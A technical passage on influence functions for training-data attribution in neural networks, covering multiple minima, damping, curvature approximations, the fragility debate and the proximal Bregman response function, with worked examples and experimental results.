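As the tilt grows, the right-hand minimum becomes shallower and moves towards the hump. The two meet and disappear at $c\approx0.385$. Beyond that value, the loss decreases all the way to the left-hand minimum, so the error jumps from 0.18 to almost 2. The estimate can't be used to predict this jump, because it uses only the tilt and the curvature at $t=1$, and that curvature is 2 in every row.

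Deleting one example out of thousands usually tilts the loss very little, so a jump like this should be rare at a sharply curved minimum. In flatter directions, a smaller tilt can cause one. For example, if the same loss were a thousand times flatter, a tilt of 0.0004 would remove the minimum.

### Why cold and warm starts disagree

A new run can end in a different minimum even when both minima still exist. With $c=0.2$, removing the example moves the top of the hump from 0 to about 0.21. A cold start at $t=0.1$ then ends at $-1.09$, whereas it ends at 1 with the full data. A warm start from the trained parameter ends at 0.88. The influence estimate of 0.90 is close to the warm-start result but far from the cold-start one.

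Smaller tilts make switching rarer, but each switch still moves the parameter by about 2. If the starting points are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, a fraction $c/2$ of them switch for small $c$, which changes the average final parameter by $-c$. The gradual movement of the two minima adds $-c/2$. The average effect of removal over cold starts is therefore three times the influence estimate, however small $c$ is, even though the estimate is accurate for nearly every individual start.

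Flat directions are another reason the result depends on initialization. When a network has more parameters than training examples, whole regions of parameter space can fit the data equally well. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point, as Bae et al. (2022) point out. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples, one fitted exactly when $a+b=2$ and the other when $a=b$. Training ends at $(1,1)$ from any start. After the second example is deleted, every point on the line $a+b=2$ fits perfectly. A warm start stays at $(1,1)$, while a cold start from $(1,-1)$ ends at $(2,0)$. The deleted example has zero gradient at $(1,1)$, so the influence estimate is zero, which again matches the warm start but not the cold start.

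Bae and colleagues call this disagreement the warm-start gap. Influence functions can still apply when the loss has several minima, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues recover them for distributions of trained models without assuming convexity.

### Damping

The Hessian has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its component along each eigenvector by the curvature $m$ there. If $m$ is 0.001, the component and any error in it are multiplied by 1,000, and if $m$ is zero, the result is undefined.

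Negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted shift. If training of the one-parameter model stops at $t=0.5$, where the curvature is $-0.25$, the formula predicts a shift of $+0.8$ for $c=0.2$. This is a shift to the right, but the tilt pushes descent to the left.

Damping replaces $m$ with $m+\lambda$ for some positive $\lambda$. Compared with the undamped formula, this scales each component by

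$$\frac{m}{m+\lambda}.$$

Damping of $\lambda=0.001$ halves a component with curvature 0.001 but shrinks one with curvature 0.1 by only 1%. With the damping of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used for their convolutional network, the flatter component would shrink to 9% of its original size.

To deal with negative curvature, the damping must be larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, preferably by a wide margin. At $t=0.5$, damping of 0.3 leaves a total curvature of only 0.05 and gives a predicted shift of $-4$, while damping of 1 gives a more reasonable $-0.27$.

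Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ to the loss during retraining. A damped estimate therefore approximates the result of retraining the model from its current parameters while penalizing movement away from them. This resembles warm-start retraining that stops after a limited number of steps.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot in practice. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied $\lambda$ for several attribution methods on two image classifiers and a GPT-2 language model. In one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score (LDS). As damping increased, the score often rose to a single peak and then fell. The best settings differed between models and datasets.

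Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall when they projected the gradients to more dimensions, although this preserves more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that this happened because the larger dimensions needed more damping, and that scores improved once they had it. They also proposed a way to choose the damping strength $\lambda$ without retraining, since finding the best value by LDS requires hundreds of retrainings, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

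### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Another remedy is to drop the part of the Hessian that can be negative. With the output gradients $g_i$ and the loss derivatives $\dot\ell_i$ and $\ddot\ell_i$ from the TRAK formula, the Hessian of a model with a single output $f(x;\theta)$ is

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\ddot\ell_i\,g_ig_i^{\top}}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\dot\ell_i\,\nabla^2f(x_i;\theta)}_{R}.$$

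The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the model's output, which holds for squared error and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so people usually add damping. The residual $R$ comes from the curvature of the network itself, and its eigenvalues can be positive or negative.

If we treat $f=t^2$ as the output of the one-parameter model and $(f-1)^2/4$ as the loss, then $G=2t^2$ and $R=t^2-1$. At $t=1$ the model fits perfectly, so $R$ is zero and the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the true Hessian. At $t=0.5$, $G$ is $0.5$ and $R$ is $-0.75$. Using $G$ alone changes the predicted shift from $+0.8$ to $-0.4$, which at least has the right sign.

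The residual is also small when the network fits nearly all its training examples, or is so wide that its output stays almost linear in the parameters throughout training. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) adds that in ReLU networks the residual vanishes within each layer but not between layers. The paper also cautions that optimization researchers adopted $G$ for its numerical stability, which does not make $R$ irrelevant to influence.

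### Approximate solvers

Even the Gauss-Newton Hessian is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoided the inverse by solving $Hv=\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*)$ for $v$, which takes only products of the Hessian with vectors. One of their solvers was conjugate gradients, an iterative method that requires positive curvature. Another, LiSSA, approximates the inverse with a series:

$$H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j.$$

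Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and each iteration estimates $H$ from a random sample of the data. The series converges only if every eigenvalue of $H$ is positive and $\alpha$ is small enough. Its terms grow in directions of negative curvature.

Stopping the series early acts much like damping. After $J$ terms, a component with curvature $m$ has reached a fraction $1-(1-\alpha m)^J$ of its final value. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 terms, that is more than 99.9% for a curvature of 0.1 but under 10% for a curvature of 0.001. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that early stopping adds implicit damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, which is 0.01 here. Someone who sets $\lambda$ to 0.0001 may be using a hundred times as much damping without knowing it. Extra explicit damping speeds up convergence, but the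 iterations then converge to the damped inverse rather than the true one, as *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) notes for a similar procedure.

For large models, the usual choice is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies $G$ in two steps. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. It then assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so each block is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a block with $10^{12}$ entries, but the two factors have only a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients.

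Zhu and Cangelosi derive a bound on EK-FAC's error that depends only on how far its eigenvalues are from the true ones. But their derivation assumes that the true and approximate matrices have the same eigenvectors. In the networks that Hong and colleagues tested, the eigenvectors matched less closely as depth increased, so the bound leaves out a source of error.

A curvature estimate can also have little effect on influence scores. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which studies vision-language models, reports that conjugate gradients on the raw Hessian gave no stable answer. A damped substitute built from the gradients of a limited set of examples was stable, but multiplying the test gradient by its inverse barely changed the gradient's direction (the alignment between the two vectors was 0.987, where 1 means the same direction). Influence scores computed this way are close to gradient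 similarity, the inner product of the training and test gradients with no inverse Hessian.

### Does better curvature give better estimates?

Since the influence formula is an approximation, a more accurate Hessian might not bring its predictions closer to the results of retraining. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and computed the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, with 50 training runs on each. To avoid favouring one method through damping, they discarded directions with an absolute curvature below 0.0001 and inverted the curvature in the remaining directions.

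Influence estimates scored higher when they used more accurate curvature. The full Hessian did about as well as or better than the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Next came the Gauss-Newton Hessian without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Every method scored lower on deeper networks, while width made less difference.

The table below shows how much each simplification contributed to the total curvature error and to the total drop in LDS between the full Hessian and K-FAC. The network had eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

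| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the residual $R$ | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Drop curvature between layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Use EK-FAC within layers | 29.6% | $-2.3$% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| Use K-FAC eigenvalues | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The size of the curvature error poorly predicted the loss in accuracy. Early in training, dropping the residual caused under 4% of the error but most of the loss in accuracy. Later, omitting the curvature between layers reduced accuracy the most. According to the abstract of *Better Hessians Matter*, the K-FAC eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the lost accuracy, but the detailed results support only the claim about error. These percentages were measured on tiny networks without damping, and the total gap between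 the methods shrank as training converged.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found gains on larger models with ASTRA, an algorithm that starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it over at most a few hundred iterations, using EK-FAC to speed up progress in flat directions. With damping held equal, ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, often to around 0.5. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, where averaging scores over several trained networks gave an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers.

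They also restricted the solution to directions whose curvature exceeded various thresholds, in networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS substantially. This seems at odds with the finding that more damping can triple the score, since damping suppresses the same directions. A likely explanation is that flat directions contain useful information but also magnify errors in the curvature estimate. The best damping would then depend on the solver's accuracy, which fits the single peak that Wang, Deng and colleagues observed.

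Two studies from late 2026 tested how well different methods retrieve relevant training examples, which is easier to check than the effect of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues searched the training data of GPT-2-type models for sentences with a particular grammatical feature or fact. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical features and was close to the best method on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, then searched for the documents containing them. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.70 on one task. With 50 documents per fact, it found 45% of those documents, while gradient similarity never exceeded 35%.

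But Yu and colleagues also found that other choices can matter more than curvature. In a harder version of this task, with misleading documents mixed in, gradient similarity initially had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 1.00, without a Hessian, when they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't shrink the gradients of confidently predicted words and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words).

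*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) cites further evidence against elaborate curvature corrections. One study found that gradient similarity often ranks examples consistently with true influence, and that errors in the inverse Hessian can make the corrected scores worse. In another, on models with 7 billion parameters, a concept-based method without curvature matched or beat EK-FAC and ran 20 times faster. The case for accurate curvature is therefore strongest for predicting the results of retraining, as in the LDS experiments, and weaker for finding relevant documents.

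### The dispute over fragility

Doubts about influence functions in deep learning go back to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on networks from a few neurons up to ResNet-50 (25.5 million parameters). All its main comparisons used warm starts.

Their smallest networks classified the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on the full dataset and picked the test flower with the highest loss. After removing an influential training example, they retrained for 7,500 steps. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. The network without weight decay had a singular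 Hessian and needed damping of 0.001, so damping may account for part of the difference.

Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the predicted size of the parameter change became especially unreliable beyond five layers. In one deeper network, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so most of the error in these small networks did not come from approximating the inverse. Basu and colleagues suspected that high curvature was the cause, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth.

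For larger networks, they used two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and the 40 most influential training images for each. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
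| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Accuracy was generally lower in the deeper networks, but the effect of weight decay was inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher without it for three of the five networks. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 items has a standard deviation of 0.16.

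The correlation also depended on the choice of examples. On the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images from the 30th percentile of influence than for the most influential ones. This supports the suspicion that Koh and Liang's result for the same kind of network was partly due to testing only the top 100 images.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, both correlation coefficients were below 0.15 for each of the two test images. But the actual effects were also unreliable. Training for two more epochs without removing any image changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

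Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure could be responsible. They repeated each Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. The largest eigenvalue still grew with network size, which counts against high curvature as the explanation. However, they retrained only the last layer after each removal and computed influence only for its parameters. The loss is convex in those parameters when the other layers are fixed, so this test removed most of the difficulty that a deeper network would add.

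They objected to the procedure with an example of estimates that were far off in size despite a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but this cannot explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues reported. Their objection to warm starts is more relevant. During retraining on MNIST, the test loss jumped around instead of settling smoothly as it did on Iris, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had defended warm starts because retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations.

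The accuracy of influence functions still fell sharply on larger networks. When Epifano and colleagues tested three architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They concluded that flawed validation provides no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, though by the same reasoning it provides little evidence of their accuracy. They could not say exactly where or why the procedure fails. Bae and colleagues had begun to answer that question in 2022 by measuring each source of disagreement separately.

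## Unfinished training and the question influence functions answer

People usually stop training a neural network before its training loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so the gradient at the final parameters is not zero. If someone deletes an example and resumes training from that point, the parameters change both because the example is gone and because the model gets more training on the others.

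### What a leftover gradient does

The earlier example of averaging ten measurements shows the problem. Their mean is 5, one of them is 14, and the other nine average 4. Suppose gradient descent starts at 0 and stops at 3, before reaching the mean. Resuming without the 14 takes the parameter up to 4, a change of $+1$. But the 14 raises the mean, so removing it should lower the result. Resuming with all ten measurements would have taken the parameter to 5, a change of $+2$. The effect of removal is the difference between the two changes, $-1$, which is hidden in the first run because the extra training also raises the parameter.

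At $\theta=3$, the influence formula gives $(3-14)/10=-1.1$. This estimate has the right sign because it uses the gradient of the removed example and ignores the leftover gradient of the training loss. Someone who compared it only with the warm start would conclude that its sign was wrong.

We can also retrain by starting a fresh run from 0 without the 14 and stopping after the same number of steps. This run ends at 60% of 4, which is 2.4, so the change is $-0.6$, about half the influence estimate. The formula estimates how far a minimum would move, and a run that stops early covers only part of that distance.

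### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

In 2022, Bae and colleagues divided the gap between leave-one-out retraining and influence estimates into five parts. They started from cold-start retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the estimate computed in practice. Below, $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged.

| Result | What changes from the row above | Name of the difference |
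|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | – | – |
| Warm-start retraining | Retraining starts from $\theta^s$ | Warm-start gap |
| Damped warm start | A penalty keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$ | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | A penalty on changed predictions replaces the training loss | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | Straight-line approximations replace the network's outputs and the removed example's loss, and a quadratic replaces the penalty on predictions | Linearization error |
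| Influence estimate | An approximate solver replaces the exact solution | Solver error |

The first three differences are called gaps because they separate the answers to different questions about removing an example, while the last two are errors in answering a fixed question. The warm-start gap comes from several minima or flat directions, and the proximity gap comes from damping.

### The proximal Bregman response function

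To make the derivation of influence functions work for unfinished training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with a similar objective that $\theta^s$ does minimize. The result is the PBRF:

$$r^b(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta^s)\big)-\epsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence

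$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s),$$

where $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model outputs $y$. This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output $y^s$. If the loss is convex in the output, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For squared error it equals half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The true labels cancel out in both cases, so minimizing this term amounts to training the model on its own predictions.

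The second term removes the example by subtracting its loss on the true label, as in the ordinary response function. The third term is the penalty equivalent to damping.

At $\epsilon=0$, the two penalties are both zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is the solution even if training stopped early. The implicit differentiation from the original derivation then gives

$$\frac{dr^b}{d\epsilon}(0)=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^s).$$

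Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ involves no approximation here. It differs from the full Hessian by a residual $R$, which vanishes when the objective has zero slope with respect to the model's outputs. The divergence has zero slope at the old outputs, so the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact slope of the PBRF.

In the example with ten measurements and no damping, the first term becomes $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, as if every measurement were 3. Subtracting a tenth of the loss on the measurement of 14 moves the minimum to 1.78, a change of $-1.22$. The influence estimate of $-1.1$ is 10% too small, the same leverage error as before.

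In this example, cold and warm starts both end at 4 if they run to convergence, so the warm-start gap is zero. The non-convergence gap is the distance from 4 to 1.78, or 2.22, and the linearization error is the distance from 1.78 to 1.9, or 0.12. These add up to 2.34, but the estimate is only 2.1 from the retrained value because the step from 1.78 to 1.9 goes back toward 4. In general, the sum of the decomposition's five parts is an upper bound on the total difference.

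### The measured gaps

Bae and colleagues applied the decomposition to models ranging from logistic regressions to a small transformer language model. For each model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The cold starts repeated the original training with the same initialization and minibatch order, then continued for half the original number of epochs. The warm starts and the runs with modified objectives started from $\theta^s$ and trained for the same number of additional epochs. They estimated influence using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

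The table gives the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data at each step, for some of the models. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network of fully connected layers, and an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Concrete is a small dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. The distances can't be compared between rows because the models have different kinds of output.

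| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
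| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three gaps together were larger than the two errors in every network, though an individual gap was sometimes smaller than an error. For AlexNet, a convolutional network, the proximity gap was smaller than the solver error. The transformer, which trained for only 10 epochs, had the largest non-convergence gap, and its two errors made up about 5% of the sum.

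These distances are weaker evidence of the influence formula's accuracy than they appear. Deleting one example usually changes a network very little, and the linearization error is only the error in predicting that small change, whereas the gaps also include movement that would occur whichever example was deleted. Suppose there were 10,000 measurements instead of ten, with the same mean and stopping point. The influence estimate for the 14 would be $-0.0011$, while the non-convergence gap would still be about 2. Even an estimator that always predicted no change would then have an error of only about 0.001.

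Correlations avoid this problem because they measure whether the estimates distinguish one deleted example from another. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the next table compares influence estimates of the change in test loss with the results of retraining and of the PBRF.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $-0.55$ | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
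| LeNet | $-0.19$ | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | $-0.16$ | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | $-0.28$ | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Influence functions agree much better with the PBRF than with either kind of retraining. For LeNet, the drop from 0.93 to 0.52 between the two coefficients suggests that a few large effects account for much of the Pearson correlation.

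The negative value for the MLP is weak evidence that influence estimates are negatively correlated with the actual effects. The corresponding Spearman correlation is 0.01, and an appendix table gives a Pearson correlation of $-0.10$ for what seems to be the same comparison. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 values has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Randomly chosen examples also tend to have small effects, which random differences between runs can easily hide.

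For logistic regression, where all three gaps disappear, the correlation between influence function estimates and actual retraining was 0.999 in the published version of Bae and colleagues' paper.

### Subtracting the effect of longer training

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Bae and colleagues tested a more direct way to deal with unfinished training, which they call two-stage retraining. They continued training twice from $\theta^s$, once with the full data and once without the example, and added the difference between the resulting parameter vectors to $\theta^s$. The Pearson correlation between two-stage retraining and influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92 on four datasets, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm starts. On MNIST, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73.

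This method could raise the correlation because it subtracts parameters, so it measures the test loss close to the original model instead of at the point that further training reached. Subtracting a fixed number from all the retrained losses would have left the correlation unchanged. The improvement supports the view that extra training caused much of the disagreement with warm starts. The PBRF still agreed better, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 on the same datasets.

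Much of this extra training was a choice, however, as even the cold starts trained for 50% longer than the original model. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining to the extent that longer training causes the disagreement. This is a fair objection to judging influence estimates by resumed training, but it doesn't apply to a cold start of the original length.

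### What changes the size of the gaps

To see which features of a network matter, Bae and colleagues varied the set-up of an MLP trained on a tenth of MNIST. Making the network wider reduced the linearization error, as expected, since wide networks behave almost linearly. Depth had no strong effect on any of the five parts, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates get worse in deeper networks. Training for more epochs reduced the non-convergence gap.

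Stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy and all of its parts, probably because it makes the loss closer to strictly convex. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it brings the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

Removing more examples at once sharply increased both the linearization error and the warm-start gap. The close match with the PBRF for single deletions is therefore weak evidence about large groups, such as those used to compute the linear datamodeling score.

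### Is the PBRF a useful target?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks are not necessarily fragile, but accurately answer a different question than people normally assume. The experiments support the claim about accuracy, at least for single deletions in fairly small networks. But much of the agreement follows from the definition of the PBRF, whose slope is the influence formula. A high correlation shows that the response is nearly linear over a change in weight of $1/N$ and that the solver works well enough. Nonlinearity and solver error therefore probably didn't cause the poor results in earlier retraining experiments, though the correlation doesn't show that anyone needs to know the PBRF.

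Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They point out that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective chosen to be close to influence functions, whereas a standard for judging several methods should not favour one of them.

It is easy to find a quantity that a given score measures exactly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, do this for feature similarity, which scores a training example by how closely the model's internal representation of it matches that of the test example. They construct a one-step update to the model's last layer that ignores the training label and changes the model's output in exact proportion to the similarity score. They offer this as a way to interpret the score, but it also shows that measuring some quantity accurately means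 little unless that quantity matters for another reason.

The main argument for the PBRF is that many uses of influence functions don't need the exact result of retraining. To test this, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST, then ranked the examples by self-influence, which is how much removing an example changes the loss on that example. The 20% with the highest PBRF scores included more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions gave similar results. Both did much better than checking examples at random, which was the only baseline in the experiment. The PBRF was therefore sufficient for this task, but a simpler score might have been too.

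The PBRF has a clearer use in developing solvers. It stays well defined when training is unfinished, and developers can compute it by optimizing the modified objective from $\theta^s$. If a new solver agrees better with the PBRF, they know it has improved, whereas a change in its agreement with retraining could have several causes.

### Further training as the standard

People who want to attribute a model's behaviour to its training data often did not train the model. They may have the final parameters and the dataset but no record of the training run, or they may lack the resources to repeat it. Wei and colleagues call this the final-model-only setting. They argue that the question in this setting should be how sensitive the final model is to a training example. Someone with access to the training algorithm can instead measure the example's contribution by retraining without it.

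Their proposed standard is to train the model further with and without the example and compare the results:

$$a_k=\mathbb E_\xi\big[g(\theta^s+\Delta_{-k}(\xi))-g(\theta^s+\Delta(\xi))\big].$$

Here $g$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, $\Delta$ is the parameter change from further training on the full data, and $\Delta_{-k}$ is the change without example $k$. The average is over random choices $\xi$, such as the order of the data. In the ten-measurement example, training to convergence gives $4-5=-1$, so the leftover gradient no longer distorts the answer.

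Short further training has useful approximations. If $\Delta$ stays small, a first-order approximation to the loss gives gradient similarity, and a second-order approximation leads to the influence formula with an additional term:

$$\frac1N(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z_k,\theta^s)+\nabla^2\ell(z_k,\theta^s)\,\Delta\big],\qquad \Delta=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla J(\theta^s).$$

The term with $\Delta$ adjusts the example's gradient to its approximate value after further training. In the ten-measurement example, $\Delta$ is 2, so the gradient for the 14 changes from $-11$ to $-9$ and the estimate changes from $-1.1$ to $-0.9$, the same estimate a fully trained model gives. Koh and Liang dropped this term, arguing that it is small near a minimum. Wei and colleagues leave it out of their experiments to match existing methods, but suggest it as a starting point for better methods.

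They tested the approximations on MLPs for four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 images and a BERT model for classifying the sentiment of sentences. For each model, they left out each of 50 or 100 training examples in turn and averaged the results of further training over 100 random seeds. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of scores but ignores their overall size.

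Gradient similarity's agreement was usually among the highest of any method at first, then fell as further training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA held steady or improved, but never reached gradient similarity's best early values. These trends fit the theory, in which curvature matters more as the parameters move further. LiSSA did consistently worse with the full Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. TRAK with only one trained model did poorly in every experiment.

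Agreement was much lower on the image and text models than on the tabular ones. So although further training is a more natural target than the PBRF, existing estimators approximate it less well. Further training also has no obvious stopping point. Too little may produce no measurable effect, and too much may produce a model that has little to do with the original.

### How predictions fade

The longer two versions of a model train on different data, the further apart they can move. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that this divergence limits prediction more than problems with the other assumptions. They found ways to address most of those problems, which concern matters such as convexity and numerical stability. They also derived a bound on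 the divergence and showed in experiments with BERT and ResNet models that influence estimates lose their predictive power as training continues. This can happen even if training involves no randomness.

Suppose training on the earlier loss, with minima at $-1$ and 1, has reached $t=0.1$ when removing an example adds a tilt of $c=0.2$. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the runs with and without the example are 0.02 apart. A first-order estimate for that step gives exactly this distance, but it does not predict which minimum either run will reach. At convergence, the run with the example is at 1 and the other is at $-1.09$, so they are 2.09 apart.

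This seems to conflict with the steady agreement Wei and colleagues found for influence functions, but they tested only a limited amount of further training and averaged over many runs, and agreement on their larger models was low from the start. They did find that agreement clearly faded for gradient similarity.

Schioppa and colleagues nevertheless found a use for influence estimates that needs only short-term accuracy. They corrected a model's wrong predictions by taking a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples. This changes the existing model while the estimate is still reliable, and the user can check directly whether the prediction has improved.

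### Target mismatch and approximation error

If two methods rank training examples differently, one may be less accurate, or they may be estimating different things. Li and colleagues separate these cases by defining a target in three parts: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the training that follows. A difference between two targets is a target mismatch, which they call specification mismatch. Approximation error is the difference between an estimate and its own target. In the five-part decomposition, the three gaps are target mismatches and the other two parts are approximation errors.

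To study mismatch without the complications of neural networks, they trained a regularized logistic regression on 20,000 FashionMNIST images. Its loss has a unique minimum, and they trained it until the gradient was almost exactly zero. They then varied one part of the target at a time and compared the rankings of 1,000 candidate examples using Kendall's $\tau$. A logit is the model's raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit.

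| Part of the target | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class logit | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a very small increase in weight ($10^{-5}$) | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a large increase in weight (0.1) | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five gradient steps | 0.957 |
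| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The last row is the most important for comparing attribution methods. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one gradient step, while influence functions estimate the inverse-Hessian response. The rankings from these two targets were almost unrelated, even for a convex model at its minimum, so a low correlation between the two methods is not evidence that either is inaccurate. The size of the mismatch will depend on the model, since other studies have found that gradient similarity often gives rankings close to those of influence functions.

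Li and colleagues found that, with the target fixed, the approximation error in first-order estimates of the loss grew with the size of the gradient step. Estimates of the logit stayed accurate because the logit is linear in this model's parameters. Inverse-Hessian estimates also got worse as the added weight increased and the new minimum moved further away.

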